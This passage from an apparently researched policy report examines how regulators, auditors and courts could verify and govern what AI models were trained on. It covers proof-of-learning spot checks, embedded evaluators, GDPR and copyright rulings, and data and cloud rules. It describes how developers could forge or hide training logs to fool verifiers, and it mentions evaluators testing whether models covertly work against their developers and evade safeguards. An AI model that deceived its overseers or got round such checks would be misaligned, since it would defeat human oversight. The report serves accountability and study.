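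*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust to manage training data, notes that checking every step would mean repeating the entire training run. A verifier would normally check only a sample. If a share f of the steps is forged and the verifier repeats n steps chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one forgery is

1 − (1 − f)^n,

assuming that a forged step always fails the check.

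| Share of steps forged | Chance of detection with 1,000 checks |
|---|---|
| 1% | More than 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 10% |

Spot checks of the training log are likely to expose a developer who replaced much of its data, but they can easily miss a small forbidden collection used for only a few training steps. The verifier has a better chance of finding such a collection if it has reason to suspect particular parts of the log and concentrates its checks there.

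Choi and colleagues add two tools. The first requires the developer to commit in advance to a random seed, the number from which a computer generates its seemingly random choices. If the seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the records, the developer cannot search afterwards for a convenient batch to explain a training step. The commitment also makes it harder to hide an earlier round of training. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* describes a developer who trains first on a private collection and then on approved data, but submits a log of only the second round. That log would start from weights that the seed could not have produced.

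The other tool relies on the tendency of models to briefly overfit to data they have just seen. This effect fades as training continues, but a verifier with weights saved partway through can check whether the model's loss on a record was temporarily low just after the step that supposedly used it. In experiments, Choi and colleagues' procedures caught a wide variety of attacks, including every attack then known from proof-of-learning research.

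The overfitting check is better at exposing false claims of use than at finding secret use. If a developer falsely claims to have trained on a licensed archive, the verifier can test the archive's documents and find no trace of them. But to detect secret training on a stranger's medical file, the verifier would need to have the file, or at least suspect that it exists, before testing for it. Only repeating the training steps can reveal an unknown extra record, and only if that record changed the weights by more than the normal noise.

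Distillation can hide the use of forbidden records from a verifier who sees only the student model's training log. A developer could train a teacher model on the records, have it generate a large amount of text, and train a student on that text alone. The student's log would be complete and accurate but contain none of the records, so the verifier would also need the teacher's log to enforce the rule.

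*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* also notes that developers may hesitate to hand over these logs for commercial reasons. The saved weights in a log are complete working models, and the records may be confidential. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for showing that a computation was done correctly without revealing its inputs, could eventually help. *zkUnlearner* (2025) applies them to unlearning and includes defences against two known forging attacks. Until such proofs are practical for the largest models, proving what a model was trained on requires an inspector whom the developer trusts with its secrets.

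### What access do auditors need?

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, because an auditor with the weights can attack the model more effectively, study its internal workings and fine-tune it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, since this access shows how the system would behave and can be used with any design. The two positions are compatible, but both are mainly about what a model does. For questions about training data, the log and the data are more useful than the weights, which add little even to LiRA.

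Auditors often want the same access to a model as people trying to copy it. The random-marker test needs token probabilities, which also made it possible to steal an output matrix from OpenAI's models. Evaluators want to read a model's hidden reasoning to find signs of deception, and the campaign that OpenAI reported in September targeted that reasoning too.

A provider can avoid this conflict by giving auditors separate access. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the non-profit evaluator METR access to internal models and their unedited reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. This works for auditors the company has chosen and bound to confidentiality, but it doesn't help a newspaper or a patient who may want to sue the company and has only the public API.

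### What embedded evaluators can see

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI went further and invited outside evaluators to work inside their companies, partly because of dissatisfaction with tests of finished models. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a model just before release misses dangers that arise while the company is still developing it or using it internally.

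Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". Its six members have company equipment and access to internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto the team's conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives "compute or training information" as an example of what is too commercially sensitive to publish, and instead offers evaluators "deep access to our information". This implies that METR can see some information about training, but it does not specifically promise that METR may search the training data.

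OpenAI was more explicit when it announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Its terms, as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, include "training and evaluation data" among the resources that assessors may receive, depending on "what each evaluation needs". The assessors have different tasks, and so receive different material:

| Assessor | Task | Training material mentioned |
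|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Relevant training data, saved versions of models, records of training interventions |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Saved versions of the model, transcripts from the run, monitoring records |
| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs |
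| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Model internals |

Most of this is not the kind of data that privacy or copyright rules are about. The transcripts record what a model did while it practised tasks, not the books, web pages and personal records that the developer collected beforehand. Apollo Research's access to "relevant training data" comes closest, but Apollo's task is to find out whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers. None of the four assessments sets out to establish whether a particular source was in the training data or whether OpenAI had a right to use it.

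The access is also narrower than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators in September. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* calls its six-week arrangement "not comparable" to that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained to NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that no assessor could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments had no standards yet and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time.

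Evaluators who find something may also be unable to publish the evidence. In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. If METR reported on training data under similar terms, readers might have to accept its conclusion without seeing the records behind it. METR could tell them so, because its agreement lets it disclose whether its findings depended significantly on redacted information.

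The public learns far less than the evaluators do. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* scored OpenAI 0 on disclosure of how it acquired the training data for its o3 and o4-mini models. OpenAI had named only broad categories, such as public information from the internet and data from partners. An embedded assessor could check much more, and OpenAI's terms already allow for access to training data. But under Transluce's agreement, for example, an assessor has to request further access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

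## Do privacy and copyright law treat a model as a store of its training data?

Under European privacy law, a model can count as personal data if someone could use it to learn about the people in its training data. Copyright courts disagree about whether a model contains copies of the works it was trained on. In November 2025, an English court found no copies of Getty Images' photographs in Stability AI's image generator. A week later, a German court found copies of the lyrics to nine songs in OpenAI's language models. If a model counts as a store of its training data, legal duties still apply to it after training.

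### The case for treating some models as personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies when a developer trains a model on personal data and when someone uses the model on a person. It regulates the model itself much less, and lawyers have usually treated models as intellectual property. In *Algorithms that remember*, Veale, Binns and Edwards (2018) asked whether attacks on models should change that treatment. They noted that companies had started to trade models instead of data, partly because fewer privacy rules applied to models.

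They relied on membership inference and on model inversion, an attack that reconstructs someone's personal features from a model. Suppose a model predicts a patient's weekly dose of a blood thinner from age, weight and a genetic marker. An attacker who knows the patient's age, weight and actual dose can run the model with each possible marker and see which prediction is closest to that dose. If the predictions are 35, 28 and 20 milligrams and the patient takes 21, the third marker is the most likely. Researchers recovered genetic markers in roughly this way from a real dosing model. Others reconstructed faces from a face-recognition system well enough for skilled workers to pick the right person out of a line-up 95% of the time.

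Some critics saw no privacy breach in the dosing attack. The attack could work on a patient who was never in the training data, because the model has learned a real medical relationship. Veale and colleagues count an attack as inversion only if it recovers features more accurately for people in the training data than for others.

Veale and colleagues start their legal argument from pseudonymised data, such as medical records with codes in place of names. The GDPR still treats these records as personal data because someone with the key can link them back to people. Veale and colleagues compare an invertible model to the coded records, and the attacker's other information about the same people to the key. The argument still applies if different companies hold the model and that information, because in *Breyer* (2016) the EU Court of Justice accepted that data can be personal even when someone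 else holds the information needed to identify the person. Membership inference reveals only that someone was in the training data, but the Court's reading of "any information" about a person in *Nowak* (2017) is broad enough to include even a fact this trivial.

If the argument is right, several parts of the GDPR would apply to vulnerable models:

| Right or duty | What it could mean for a model | Difficulty |
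|---|---|---|
| Information about sources and recipients | A company that receives a model publishes where it came from | The company usually cannot contact the people in the data |
| Erasure | The developer retrains without the person's data or alters the model | Retraining is expensive, and removing one person rarely changes much |
| Objection | The developer stops using the person's data in the model | One person might be able to veto the whole model |
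| Security | Passing on an invertible model without a legal basis could be a data breach | This would discourage a trade that lets the raw data stay where it is |
| Limits on storage | The developer retires old models or makes them gradually forget | Few existing systems can forget |

Veale and colleagues did not recommend basing AI governance on whether a model can be inverted. They called it "disconnected and arbitrary" to make people's rights depend on a security flaw, since a model that resists inversion can still be used to profile people harmfully. They also knew of no inversion attacks outside research. They expected leaks to be hard to prove, because a regulator with full access to a model may still lack the matching data an attacker would use.

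### The case against

Leiser and Dechesne replied in *Governing machine learning models* that even a vulnerable model holds only anonymous data. Unlike a database, a model has no entries that someone can find, correct or delete, only numerical correlations that mean nothing to a reader. They argue that in the face-recognition example, the worker identifies the person using knowledge that is not in the model.

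Leiser and Dechesne also read *Breyer* more narrowly. The Court considered whether the website operator had legal means of identifying its visitors, and said that identification is not a realistic risk if the law prohibits it or it takes disproportionate effort. They argue that attacks on models are crimes, at least in the United Kingdom, which makes it an offence to re-identify people in de-identified data without the consent of whoever de-identified it, so treating the model as personal data would impose new duties on the victim of a crime. They would rather see the attacker prosecuted and rely on existing rules about training data and security. They add that a company must take reasonable steps to keep a model secret if it wants trade-secret protection, and that this secrecy also protects the people in the data.

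This reply works better for the attacks of 2018 than for chatbots. A chatbot may reveal someone's phone number in answer to an innocent question, even if the user has no criminal intent or special skill. Trade-secret law also doesn't protect people in a model's training data if the developer publishes the weights.

### When is a model anonymous?

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators, addressed the question in December 2024 at the Irish regulator's request. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concludes that regulators must decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. According to LexBlog, this rejected the "Hamburg thesis", the argument by Hamburg's privacy regulator that language models do not store personal data. The Board reasoned that information can relate to a person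 even when it is encoded in a form that nobody can read directly.

A model is anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, it is very unlikely that anyone will extract personal data about them directly from the model or obtain it, intentionally or not, through queries. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account cost, time and available technology. They should also consider people who were never meant to have access. A model built to supply personal data, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, cannot be anonymous.

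Because the test covers every person, a model fails it if an attack exposes even a few people, however low the attack's AUC. The number of people who use the model also matters. Suppose a chatbot reveals someone's address in one answer out of ten million. This would happen about once in 27 years in an office tool that gives a thousand answers a day, but 100 times a day in a public service that gives a billion. The EDPB therefore lets regulators expect different levels of testing for an internal model and a public one. It gives no figure for how unlikely a leak has to be, so two regulators could reach different conclusions from the same test results.

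The Board suggests testing for:

- membership inference, and attribute inference, which works out an unknown fact about a person;
- regurgitation, in which the model's output repeats its training data;
- exfiltration, or getting data out of the model;
- model inversion and other ways of reconstructing the training data.

It warns that passing these tests is evidence only that the model resists the attacks the developer tried. ChatGPT, for example, seemed to leak very little until the 2023 attack.

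For this reason, the Board also wants regulators to examine how the developer made the model, including which sources it chose or excluded, how it filtered personal data, and whether it used protections such as differential privacy. Ideally, the developer's records should include the web addresses of sources, the protective measures for each source, risk assessments, the ratio of training data to weights, and reports on who tested the model, when and how. If a regulator still cannot confirm that the measures worked, it may conclude that the developer has broken its duty to demonstrate compliance.

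This largely solves the problem of proof that worried Veale and colleagues, because the burden moves from outsiders to the developer, who has to show that the model doesn't leak.

The result of the test can determine whether an earlier violation affects a model's later use. If a developer trained a model on personal data unlawfully but can show that the model is now anonymous, the Board considers that the GDPR does not apply to running it, though regulators can still penalise the training. If the model retains personal data, a company that deploys someone else's model should first check where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has found a violation.

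A later ruling may narrow the definition of personal data for companies that only receive a model. In *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), the EU Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data is not necessarily personal data for every recipient, because some recipients may have no reasonable way to identify anyone. A company that buys a dosing model and has no other information about the patients could try this argument. It would be much less convincing for a chatbot that recites names and phone numbers, because users don't need a key to identify the people.

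### Song lyrics in Munich

GEMA, a German society that manages songwriters' rights, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, including "Atemlos" and "Über den Wolken". It argued that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had memorised the lyrics and could reproduce them almost word for word, according to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*. Chambers' *The historic ruling of the Regional Court in Munich* reports that OpenAI replied that its models reflect statistical patterns and do not store specific texts.

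The court's main technical evidence was a simple form of training-data extraction. According to the law firm Peterka Partners, the models produced nearly identical lyrics in response to simple prompts, and the court took this as proof that the weights contained the lyrics. That inference is sound for long, distinctive texts. OpenAI's description of its models may also be accurate, and it is consistent with the finding because a statistical pattern can be detailed enough to determine a whole song.

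The Munich Regional Court held that both the memorised text in the model and the text in its answers were reproductions under copyright law. European law's exception for text and data mining lets developers copy works to analyse them automatically. The court applied this exception to copies made while preparing training data, but not to the training itself (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*). It ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany. The case is now pending at Munich's Higher Regional Court, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*.

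Wyczik, in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, objects that the court treated a side effect of training as copying. In his view, this stretches the meaning of "reproduction" and undermines the exception for text and data mining. The second criticism is stronger, because developers cannot fully predict what a model will memorise. An exception that allows them to prepare the data but not to store any of it in the weights therefore offers little certainty. But the lyrics are just as recoverable when the model memorises them by accident.

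If higher courts uphold the Munich ruling, an output filter will not be enough to comply, because the copy in the weights infringes even if no user sees the text. Whether a model contains a copy will also differ from work to work. Llama 3.1 70B would probably count as containing a copy of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, which researchers extracted almost in full, but not of *Sandman Slim*, although both were in its training data. Text that emerges only after thousands of attempts or special fine-tuning would be a harder case, because the evidence in Munich came from simple prompts.

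### Photographs in London

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, brought a broader case against Stability AI over its image generator, Stable Diffusion, but dropped most of its copyright claims before judgment. According to SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case*, Getty dropped its claim about training because it could not link the training to the UK, and its claim about the model's outputs after Stability blocked the prompts in question.

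That left Getty's claim that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported into the UK. Getty won several parts of this argument. The judge accepted that an intangible thing like a model could be an "article" under the relevant law. Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI* notes that she also found evidence that Getty's photographs were in the training data, treated downloads of the weights in the UK as importation, and found that Stability knew or had reason to know the relevant facts. Stability's staff had discussed how often Getty's watermarks appeared.

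Getty's claim failed because the judge found that the weights "do not store an infringing copy" (quoted in Wiggin, 2025). But Getty had not argued that they did. William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI* explains that Getty considered the model an infringing copy because making its weights in the UK would have infringed copyright. The judge therefore did not have to weigh competing evidence about memorisation, so her finding is weak evidence about whether other image generators store some of their training images.

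| | *GEMA v OpenAI* | *Getty Images v Stability AI* |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant's argument about the model | It contains the lyrics | Making it would have infringed copyright in the UK |
| Evidence of copies in the weights | Near-identical lyrics from simple prompts | None relied on |
| Finding | The memorised lyrics are reproductions | The weights store no copies |

The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest, because the English judge was not shown a model reproducing protected works. An English court with evidence like GEMA's could still find that a model contains a copy.

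Getty received permission to appeal in December 2025. It argues that an "infringing copy" does not have to contain an actual copy (Tobitt, 2025). Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026) reports that the case reached the Court of Appeal in November 2026. If Getty wins, claimants in cases like this one will not need to extract training data from the model, because liability will depend on how the developer made it. Even then, developers might easily avoid the ruling. Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that only the downloadable version of Stable Diffusion enters the UK, while the web version runs on servers abroad and would presumably not infringe.

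### Will the EU Court of Justice settle the question?

The Munich court saw no need to refer the lyrics case to the EU Court of Justice, according to Grünecker's *AI and Copyright Law* (2025). A Hungarian court did refer a different case, in which the news publisher Like Company accuses Google of training its Gemini models on the publisher's articles and reusing those articles in the chatbot's answers.

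In November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, one of the Court's advisers, recommended that it decline to answer the questions about training. One reason was that there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on the articles, according to the Court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (CJEU, 2026). The other was that the publisher's right covers "online use" of press articles, and training is not such a use. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he nevertheless discussed training, including the legal status of the trained model, and said that training on protected works involves reproducing them. His opinion does not bind the judges, but if they follow his advice on the training questions, this case will not decide whether a model contains copies of its training data.

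The difficulty facing Like Company shows why the burden of proof matters. In a copyright case, the claimant normally has to prove copying. GEMA could do so with a few prompts because the models reproduced the lyrics, but a publisher whose articles the model does not reproduce has to find other evidence. Under the EDPB's approach to privacy, a failed attack is not enough to clear the developer, because the regulator can still ask for the developer's records.

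Records also matter in copyright law, even when a model reproduces a work. The exception for text and data mining covers a work only if the developer had lawful access to it and the owner had not reserved their rights. To decide whether a developer was allowed to copy lyrics for analysis, a court needs to know where and when the developer obtained them.

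## What can be governed besides the model, and would it help?

Governments can also regulate the data that goes into a model, the records of its training, the companies that build and deploy it, and the computers it runs on. Rules on data and training records would help most with leaks and with checking what a developer trained on. They would help much less with copying, because someone can copy a model by training another one on its answers.

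### Five proposals for regulating data

Hausenloy and colleagues cite the attacks as a reason for data governance and recommend five rules for the people and companies that produce, sell and train on data. They did not test any of the rules, so the case for each depends on how it would work.

One rule would use canaries, which are random markers added to documents. The publisher of a document containing, say, dangerous biological information would add a canary and register it with a regulator. The regulator would privately tell AI developers which canaries to look for, and developers would have to scan their training data and remove every document that contained one.

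This conflicts with the other use of random markers, which is to prove that a developer trained on a text. A dishonest developer who knows the marker can delete it and still train on the document, and a later test of the model would find no trace of it. The publisher could add a second marker that developers don't know about. But the scheme covers only documents whose publishers take part, and a paraphrase or an older copy would carry no marker.

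Hausenloy and colleagues would also require developers to filter their training data automatically. A government agency would define what counts as harmful, and auditors would check the filters. This is the most direct remedy for leakage, because a model cannot memorise a phone number that was never in its training data. But it is hard to decide what to remove and then find it all. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that a model may need to see racist text to recognise racism. Gupta and colleagues note that lists of banned words and websites ignore context, while AI classifiers handle context better but are still far from perfect.

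Under the reporting rule, developers and data vendors would disclose their training data, its sources and how they filtered it to a government auditor through a secure platform. The auditor would no longer have to infer the data from the model. But the rule would apply only above a threshold, such as a certain training cost. A developer who distils a large model into a small one could stay below that threshold, so the rule would miss many of the same copies that a compute threshold misses.

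Another rule would make developers protect their data sets, and the programs that generate synthetic data, as carefully as they protect weights. A thief with the training data could build a similar model without querying the original. Encryption and access controls would make that harder, but they would not stop data from leaking through a model's answers. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that there are few accepted defences against such leaks, and suggest monitoring outputs or limiting how much each customer can extract. The limit would have to be very low to stop distillation as well, since a student model can improve greatly from only 1,000 reasoning traces.

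Finally, data vendors would have to verify the identity of customers who buy large or sensitive data sets, as banks do with their clients, and report those identities to the government. A developer that scrapes the web or generates its own data would avoid these checks. The checks might be more useful if they also covered companies that sell access to models, since a copier trains on the outputs of those models. They would then have to catch fraudulent accounts like those Anthropic reported.

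Hausenloy and colleagues would introduce canaries first, then reporting and customer checks, and add filtering and security requirements only if necessary. That order keeps early costs low, but it leaves the best remedy for leakage until last.

### Does controlling data control capability?

Hausenloy and colleagues mainly want data rules to keep dangerous capabilities out of models. Gupta and colleagues had similarly argued in September 2024 that a small model with the right data can match a much larger one, so rules based on size or compute will miss it. For example, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights beat GPT-3.5 at answering questions after researchers fine-tuned it to use retrieved documents. Conversely, a model with trillions of weights might never be able to reason about chemical weapons if it had trained only on Shakespeare.

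Some of their other evidence is weaker than it looks. They report that researchers raised accuracy on a standard image test from 81.8% to 84.4% in less than a year while cutting computation by 42%, from 17.6 to 10.2 billion operations. Those operation counts are far too small to be for training. They measure the computation needed to process one image, whereas legal thresholds count training computation.

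Newer results, such as the mathematics scores of DeepSeek's small student model, support the main claim. But that model was trained on data generated by the much larger R1, so someone still had to build R1 first. The success of training on just 1,000 reasoning traces is also a problem for data governance, because a file that small is easy to copy and hide.

Gupta and colleagues suggest a way to choose between limiting a model and limiting its data. They hypothesize that a model first needs enough weights to produce well-formed output, which they call fluency, and that better data then improves its correctness more than extra weights would. By plotting fluency and correctness for each risky task, a developer could judge whether to shrink the model or remove some of its data. This evaluation was still under development.

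Removing dangerous documents from training data may not remove a dangerous skill. Gupta and colleagues themselves describe "derivation", in which a model combines harmless information into something new, as a person might design a toy rocket from introductory physics and chemistry textbooks. Users can also supply missing information after training, for instance by describing a software flaw to a coding model and asking for an attack. Filtering could prevent this only by removing much of what the model needs to write code.

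Data is also harder to control than computing power. Training a frontier model takes a building full of specialised chips, but anyone who has its training data can copy it cheaply and carry it on hard drives. Hausenloy and colleagues hope that a shortage of good data will give regulators some control, and cite estimates that developers could run out of public text between 2026 and 2032. They add that data needs grow roughly in line with compute, but the research they cite implies slower growth. Training compute is proportional to weights × tokens, and the most efficient approach is to increase both in equal proportion. Therefore

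tokens = constant × √operations,

and a hundred times as much compute calls for only about ten times as much data.

Synthetic data could ease the shortage further, and a developer can generate it in secret. Safeguards on released models would not necessarily prevent this because, as Hausenloy and colleagues note, a developer could generate dangerous training text with an earlier version of a model, before safeguards are added.

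Defenders of model tests can reply that capability causes harm, and that tests measure it directly while data predicts it only roughly. This is largely right for dangerous capabilities. A good test can detect a skill whether the model learned it from a forbidden document, a combination of harmless ones or another model's answers. Hausenloy and colleagues also accept that some behaviour may not trace back to particular training examples. But a test shows only the minimum a model can do, so data rules could still serve as a backup. The argument also doesn't apply to duties about the data itself, such as a duty not to train on stolen medical records.

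### Keeping evidence from training

*SoK* (Chandrasekaran, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that "a model should never be separated from its logs" and that developers should collect evidence during training instead of relying on inspections of the finished model. If a developer says it has removed someone's record by retraining, an auditor who can read the code only has to check that the code leaves the record out. Without that access, the auditor has to query the model and use membership inference, which produces many false positives.

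Logs would solve much of the verification problem, but they take up a lot of storage and contain sensitive information. If a model has a trillion weights stored at two bytes each, one saved copy takes up 2 terabytes and a thousand copies take up 2,000 terabytes. Chandrasekaran and colleagues say that developers must remove confidential information from logs because auditors may see them. But an auditor needs the exact records used in a training step to repeat it, including any personal data. Repeating the step on the developer's own machines would at least avoid creating another copy of those records.

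Developers may also give auditors false evidence. Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite research showing that a company can evade a fairness audit by using a simpler, easily explained stand-in for its real model. With training logs, an auditor can check that the last saved weights match the deployed model, but the records in the log could still be false. A developer who would gain G by hiding a data source, and would pay a fine F if caught, has a financial reason to be honest only if

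chance of detection × F > G.

Spot checks of a training log might have only a 10% chance of catching a small forgery, so the fine would have to be more than ten times the gain to deter it. Employees who know what the company did could make detection more likely, which is a reason to protect whistleblowers.

### What European law requires

The EU AI Act's duty to publish a summary of training content took effect on 2 August 2025, but developers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027. Developers use the European Commission's template to name their main public data sets, describe any licensed data and list the web domains that supplied the most content (the top 10% for large companies). They also report synthetic data and the models that generated it. A newspaper could learn from a summary that a developer had collected content from its website, but not which articles the developer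 used. An honest summary would also reveal distillation, but someone who copied a model illicitly would have a reason to lie.

The Commission can demand more information than developers must publish. Article 91 lets it request any additional information it needs to judge whether a developer is complying with the Act. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself, with access to source code if necessary. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. They address the verification argument much better than the public summaries do, but only for developers that supply the European market.

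A developer that gives the Commission false or incomplete information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large company with a 10% chance of getting caught, the expected fine is at most 0.3% of turnover, which may be less than a valuable data source is worth.

### California's law and the trade-secret objection

California's AB 2013 became law in September 2024, with a first deadline of 1 January 2026. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that developers must post a summary covering 12 topics before they offer a generative AI system to Californians. The topics include the sources or owners of the data, whether it contains personal information or copyrighted material, when the developer collected it, and whether the developer used synthetic data.

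The law covers free and paid systems released from 2022 onward. It has no minimum company size and no general exemption for models with published weights, so it could apply to a cheap copy far below any compute threshold if the maker offers it to the public in California. The law sets no penalties of its own. According to a legislative analysis, the state was expected to enforce it through California's general unfair competition law.

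Disclosures about training data have been vague so far. OpenAI lists public material, data from partners, users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and says collection began around 2018. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also names only broad categories in its summary. An illustrator could not tell from either disclosure whether the company had trained on a particular drawing.

xAI sued California in December 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), the company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". It also argues that the law is too vague and violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak about how it builds its models. California replies that the summaries are factual statements about a product and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish.

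On 4 March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law for xAI while the case continues. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that the judge found only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, not that the law is constitutional. An appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November.

Much depends on how strictly the appeals court reviews the law. xAI wants the court to make California prove that the law serves a compelling interest and is tightly fitted to it. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues for a more relaxed standard, because the law gives people accurate information about products and does not seem to burden xAI unduly. The court's choice of standard may influence how courts treat other AI transparency laws, according to Lawfare.

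The trade-secret objection is weak against summaries as general as the ones those companies have published, even if xAI is right that a partial account could give rivals some ideas. The objection gets stronger as disclosures become more useful, because a list detailed enough to show whether a developer used a particular drawing would also tell competitors a great deal. The confidential reports to a regulator that Hausenloy and colleagues propose would avoid much of this conflict, but the public would have to trust the regulator's conclusions, and the regulator would hold another collection of trade secrets and personal data that someone could steal.

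### Rules for products, companies and cloud services

In June 2026, Goemans and colleagues argued that pre-release tests increasingly fail to predict what people can later do with a model. A Qwen model with only 4 billion weights performed as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini when it was given extra computation to answer. Tools can also add new abilities. Google's Big Sleep, which gives a language model a code browser and a debugger, was the first such agent to find a previously unknown software vulnerability. Once the design of such a system is public, anyone can reuse it.

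Restricted assets, such as classified data or a government's weapons expertise, could improve performance further. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would. They admit that the effect of truly restricted assets is hard to estimate, and only a few organisations have them. Extra computation and tools are much more widely available, and they make copying more dangerous because someone with an inferior copy can use them to recover some of the missing performance.

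Goemans and colleagues would give a company some responsibility for testing its product and reducing its risks if the product is much more capable than the model inside it. Singhal (2026) goes further in *The Conscience Fallacy*, arguing that safety is a property of the whole deployed system, including the people who use it, so securing the model alone cannot establish it. Product rules could also reduce leaks by requiring filters on what users see. However, the few risky products are hard to find among the many built on the same models.

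Governments can also regulate a company as a whole, for example by requiring internal reporting channels, a safety department or a licence to operate. Such rules can cover small and unreleased models and make someone responsible for keeping accurate training records. Goemans and colleagues warn that the rules may become a box-ticking exercise, favour established companies and work poorly for models whose weights anyone can download. The rules also would not reach someone who copies a model anonymously.

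For AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, Goemans and colleagues suggest identifiers that let people trace an action to a particular agent, as well as limits on access. Someone running an agent on a private copy of a model could leave the identifier out, although websites and other services could refuse agents that lack one.

Cloud rules come closest to dealing with copies, because a copy has to run somewhere. A cloud company could verify customers' identities, scan some of their activity for misuse, or look for unusual patterns of computation. Goemans and colleagues think these methods would work best together. For example, a warning from a content classifier combined with a sudden jump in computation might justify inspecting a customer's logs, unless the customer was a verified user with a legitimate purpose. But monitoring may conflict with privacy law and contracts,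 and misuse may be hard to distinguish from other heavy computing. Cloud monitoring would also miss a copy that runs on its owner's own hardware.

Governments can also prepare for misuse that no AI rule prevents. For example, suppliers of synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences. Screening works the same way whether a customer got help from a tested model, a copy of one or no AI at all.

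Critics could object that tools and extra computation achieve little without a strong base model, so the model is still the best place to intervene. Goemans and colleagues accept that many of the best-known examples used models at or near the frontier, but answer that as widely available models improve, more people will be able to do dangerous things with them, even if the most capable systems still depend on frontier models. They still want model-level governance "complemented rather than replaced". They would also change the tests to measure what someone with given resources could get a model to do in a given time. Such tests could measure how much of a dangerous skill a copier could distil, or how much training data an attacker could extract.

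| Remedy | Copying | Leakage | Failed verification | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canaries | No | Partly | Partly | Unmarked text; developers who delete markers they know about |
| Data filtering | Only if it keeps a skill out of the original | Yes | No | Filter errors; skills derived from harmless data |
| Confidential data reports | No | Partly | Yes, if accurate | False reports; developers below the threshold |
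| Data security | Only copying from stolen data | No | No | Anything a model's answers reveal |
| Customer checks | Partly, if they cover access to models | No | Partly | False identities; scraped and synthetic data |
| Training logs | No | Partly | Yes | Cost; confidentiality; small forgeries |
| Public summaries | Partly, if they name the teacher model | No | Partly | Use of individual works; false answers |
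| Product rules | No | Partly | No | Finding the risky products |
| Company rules | No | Partly | Partly | Anonymous copiers; box-ticking |
| Agent rules | Partly | No | No | Private agents without identifiers |
| Cloud monitoring | Partly | No | No | Privacy; copies on private hardware |
| Societal resilience | Limits the harm from misuse | No | No | Misuse that needs no supplies or services that others can control |
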